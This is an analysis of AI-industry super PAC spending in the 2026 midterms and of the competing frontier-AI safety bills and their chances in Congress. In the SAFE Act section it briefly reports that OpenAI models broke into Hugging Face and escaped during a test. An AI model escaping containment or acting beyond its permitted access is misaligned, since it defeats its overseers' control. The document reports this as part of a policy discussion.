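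One advertisement in Kansas did mention AI. In it, the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, promoted the technology and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The group supported Republican senator Roger Marshall, who lost his seat.

### How much of the money came from AI?

Many accounts combine AI and cryptocurrency money. The technology writer Molly White, who tracks both, put the total at $250 million in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Cryptocurrency committees spent about $170 million of it, according to her later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). AI committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, a figure that includes groups that want opposite policies.

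By the morning after the election, news organisations had called 12 competitive races in which the AI or cryptocurrency industry had spent money. The candidates backed by the super PACs had lost nine of them, and the super PACs had spent $74.7 million on those nine. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race, where White lists no AI spending. AI groups had spent only about $7 million across the nine races.

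AI committees mostly stayed out of close general elections. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested ones. The two big networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, where fewer people vote and the winner in a safe district is almost certain to reach Congress. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

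Spending in a safe seat buys the winner's goodwill and improves a committee's win record, but it rarely affects who wins. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The table gives White's figures for the main competitive races with AI money, along with two that attracted only cryptocurrency money.

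| Race | AI money | Cryptocurrency money | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | $810,000 for Rogers | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | None listed | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | $700,000 for Hinson | Josh Turek (D) |
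| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Over $200,000 for Marques or against Figures | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | None listed | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, $612,000 against her in the general election | None listed | Don Davis (D) |
| Ohio Senate | None listed | Over $64 million for Jon Husted (R) or against Brown | Sherrod Brown (D) |
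| Texas Senate | None listed | $1.4 million, mainly for Ken Paxton (R) | James Talarico (D) |

The money in Alabama and Colorado came from Public First's network. In the Colorado primary, Rutinel also received $977,000 in support from a super PAC that campaigns mainly for AI regulation, although a cryptocurrency billionaire funds it.

### The loss in South Carolina

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican. White gives a figure of nearly $4.1 million for the primary runoff and general election combined. Neither writer explains the difference.

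Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat Graham, called her "Data Center Darline", so AI was an issue in the campaign, at least through data centres.

But her victory does not show that it did. On the same night Democrats took Senate seats from Republicans in Ohio and Texas, where White lists no AI money, and in Iowa and Kansas, where there was very little. A national swing towards the Democrats could explain all five results. Isolating the effect of AI would require estimating how a Democrat in South Carolina would have done without the issue, perhaps by asking voters who changed sides why. Graham might even have lost by slightly more without the advertisements.

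Ballot measures are better evidence because they separate the issue from the candidates. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures that day. Those votes should worry politicians who want to build data centres, but they do not measure voters' views on testing frontier models.

### The primary in New York

The AI networks spent the most on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's combined total is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about two-fifths of the two networks' primary spending.

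Bores, who had written an AI law, finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated Bores but did not replace him with an opponent of such laws. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and lost, so money alone did not decide the race.

A legislator could conclude from the New York race that writing an AI law can bring $8 million of hostile advertising, but also an even larger sum in support. In 2025 Leading the Future was largely unopposed. Having a rich opponent probably reduces its power to frighten people more than any single defeat does.

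Sledge suggests that this one race persuaded the industry to keep a lower profile. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centres and AI that nobody asked for. That may explain the retreat from close races, although the network had just spent millions in one district and may also have wanted to save money.

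### How the super PACs explained the results

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". This is a convenient reading, since many of Public First's own candidates also lost, including Bores in New York and Marques in Alabama. According to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. If voters had been punishing opponents of regulation, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future, but the tally doesn't show that they did.

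Fairshake pointed to its win rate, which White considers inflated. Sam Altman had been more pessimistic than either group even before the vote. In October he said AI money in politics was clearly not working, though his company's president was one of the main donors.

Altman was probably right about elections, but super PACs also exist to influence people already in office. A senator could drop a bill because of what happened to Bores, and that effect would not show up in election results.

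### What Democrats can do without a new law

The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. Any bill the old one has not passed by then dies, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, for example, has been with Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee since September 2025. A Democrat will chair that committee in the next Congress, probably Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat. In October she published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

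From January, a Democratic speaker will also decide which AI bills get a vote on the House floor. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One measure would have required developers of advanced AI to undergo outside audits and report incidents. Mike Johnson could prevent a vote on such a bill while he was speaker.

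Committees can also issue subpoenas. A Democratic chair could try to compel the testimony that Altman declined to give Hawley in September and obtain the White House's secret testing framework. The administration might fight a demand for the framework in court, but it could no longer simply ignore senators' letters.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats take over. Nvidia is likely to be an early target. In the first week of December, members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had not known about it.

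Congress's most useful power may be its control of funding. It could raise CAISI's small budget in an ordinary spending bill, without deciding who may release a model.

### The five main proposals

Members of Congress have offered many AI bills, but five proposals cover most of the choices about frontier models.

| Proposal | Testing duty | Power to block release | Liability | State law | Sponsors |
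|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations evaluate models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Yes | In a separate bill, the CLAIM Act | Stronger state laws survive | Lori Trahan (D). Jay Obernolte (R) led the July version with her |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations evaluate models | Developers need government approval before release | No new scheme reported | Stronger state laws survive | Adam Schiff (D) |
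| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or public use | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Developers answer for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Federal rules are a minimum | Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Thune–Klobuchar plan | Developers test for catastrophic risks and report them | Yes, in a September Senate draft | A "duty of care" | The September draft would override state AI laws | John Thune (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) |
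| Sanders–Casar proposal | A new federal department polices the industry | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Up to 20 years in prison | No rule reported | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) |

#### FRONTIER

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Obernolte and Trahan published a draft in June and introduced a new version in July as H.R. 9925. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be a "frontier developer", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). That threshold is ten times the one in the draft bill that Anthropic showed to Congress.

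The duties grow with the developer's size. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, explains that every frontier developer would have to publish information about its models and report incidents. A company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and have an independent audit each year. A third tier would cover the largest developers. So a start-up that had trained one large model for $300 million would have to report incidents but would not need an audit.

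*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's draft used the same numbers but also required the risk to be imminent, which is harder to prove.

The July version still overrode state law in three areas. The revised version does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor, though Trahan says she is still talking to him. The revised version would let the government block dangerous models but, unlike the SAFE draft, would not set the standards a safe model has to meet, so officials would have to decide case by case what counted as dangerous.

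Trahan put liability in a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This lets a Republican support audits without also voting to make lawsuits easier.

#### MONITOR

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three December bills that would require every developer of an advanced model to get permission before releasing it.

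Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That fits how officials treated GPT-5.6 in June, but not the voluntary system in that month's executive order. The act would at least give companies a legal procedure, which Anthropic lacked when it lost Fable 5.

In September Schiff had seemed to want something milder. He praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in his essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) and called for a law to require them everywhere. Monitors can report a danger but cannot stop a release unless someone gives them that power.

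#### SAFE

Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. It is the only one of the three December bills with a Republican sponsor, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which could catch a dangerous model earlier than a check just before public release. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped during a test, so the evaluators' tests would need good containment too.

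The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep "meaningful human oversight" of the work. CAISI could use this power to forbid fully automated AI research. No other bill deals so directly with the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei.

Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy supports it partly because it would leave Utah free to set its own safeguards, an argument that resembles the one Republican governors made against the moratorium in 2025.

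The draft's main weakness is its slow timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. Even if Trump signed it on the first day of the new Congress, those measures would not apply until July 2028.

#### The Senate plan

The Thune–Klobuchar plan is the hardest to describe because most of what is known about it comes from unnamed aides and lobbyists. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that negotiators might let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would let the government block models and would override state AI laws. *US Senate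 negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that federal courts would also have a role. None of the three identifies the draft as Thune and Klobuchar's, but it was the main bipartisan effort in the Senate at the time and closely resembles their plan.

A duty of care would not go out of date as a list of tests might, but it would leave developers unsure what was reasonable until an official or a judge decided.

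On 10 September, senators were expected to introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill as early as the following week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described arguments over how far the bill should go. The talks had stalled by the day of the White House accord, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The plan is not among the three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues listed in December.

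#### The ban

Sanders presented his bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence whose head would sit in the Cabinet, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The president chooses Cabinet members, so Trump would decide who ran the department until January 2029. His choice would matter less than it would under a licensing system, because the statute itself would forbid superintelligence, but officials would still have to decide which systems counted as superintelligence.

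### How many votes would a bill need?

If every member votes, a bill needs 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate, or 50 plus the vice president's tie-breaking vote. In practice, most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto requires two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

Democrats had 47 senators in the old Congress and took at least six seats from Republicans, in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. If they kept all their own seats, they will have at least 53. They would then need up to seven Republicans to reach 60 votes, and up to 14 to override a veto. In the House, a party with the smallest possible majority would need 72 members of the other party to override a veto, and one fewer for each extra seat it held.

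The seven Republican senators needed might include Hawley, Thune, Kevin Cramer and John Kennedy, but only Hawley, who already has a testing bill, has committed himself to compulsory tests. Cramer and Kennedy contradicted Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. Thune told reporters that for frontier models "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Thom Tillis also rejected the hoax claim, but he is retiring.

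Democrats could not avoid the 60-vote rule by putting a model-testing law in a budget bill, because a testing requirement has even less to do with federal spending than the 2025 moratorium did.

Trump is less certain to veto a bill than his posts suggest. Thune said the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails, as Kight (2026) reported in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*. Thune was trying to negotiate a bill at the time, so he had reason to sound hopeful. But Trump had changed his mind before, signing the June order 12 days after he rejected nearly the same text.

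### Which coalition could pass each bill?

A bill based on the Thune–Klobuchar plan has the best chance of reaching 60 votes. If Thune brought even a small group of Republicans with him, they and the Democrats could end a filibuster, and his support would make it easier for Trump to sign. The difficulty is that Trump and Cruz want one national standard instead of separate state laws, which the draft included in September. Democrats had some reason to accept that standard when Republicans controlled both chambers, but they have less now.

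Democrats' allies have told them not to accept a broad override of state AI laws. Two days after Stan reported on the draft, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards, and that the government, not the companies, should set binding rules. Consumer groups and the conservative Institute for Family Studies both signed the letter, which ARI (2026) published. Democrats who accepted a broad override would therefore anger groups on the right as well as the left.

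The revised FRONTIER Act could pass the House with Democratic votes alone if the party stayed united, which is not certain. Ted Lieu said the June draft left out too many issues, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*, while the California Democrat Scott Peters praised the July version because it set uniform standards. In the Senate the bill would need Republicans like Obernolte, who said in July that developers needed "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan could probably win some of them back by restoring a narrow override, perhaps limited to audits and incident reports, but she would lose some Democrats with each state power she gave up.

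Trump might find this bill the easiest to accept. Its audits resemble what six companies have already promised him, and it does not create a licensing system. Sacks would still object to the power to block a model. If that were the last obstacle, the sponsors could require a court order, as Anthropic's draft did, but with a lower standard of proof.

The SAFE draft has a plausible majority in the House but no obvious route to 60 votes in the Senate. Hawley might like its liability rules, and Republicans who care about states' rights might like its floor. Neither is likely to welcome a federal agency that limits how fast American models improve, since most of their colleagues fear losing to China. Removing those limits would make the bill easier to pass, but would also remove what distinguishes it from rival bills.

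MONITOR would probably fail in the Senate, and Trump would almost certainly veto it if it passed. Bannon's supporters called for a government approval requirement in May, but few Republican legislators have followed them, and even Hawley's bill sets no passing standard. Schiff, MONITOR's sponsor, led the prosecution in Trump's first impeachment trial, which makes Trump unlikely to sign the bill. A major accident might win more votes for licensing, but a Republican would then probably have to take over the bill.

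The Sanders–Casar ban has no realistic coalition in this Congress or the next. Many Democrats want to regulate AI development without stopping it, and Bannon agrees with Sanders about corporate power but not about a treaty with China. The proposal can still help other bills by making them look moderate.

Smaller measures may attract more Republicans than any of the five. In July Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow them down or shut them off (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). The bill would not require companies to delay releases, so the usual argument about losing time to China hardly applies. But a shutdown switch helps only if somebody notices the danger in time, and a developer cannot switch off copies running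 outside its own computers.

Congress could attach any of these measures to the annual defence bill. A president who vetoes that bill also holds up money for the armed forces. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Democrats will need Republican votes for the next defence bill, so they would probably have to choose a testing measure that Republicans on the armed services committees could defend on national-security grounds.
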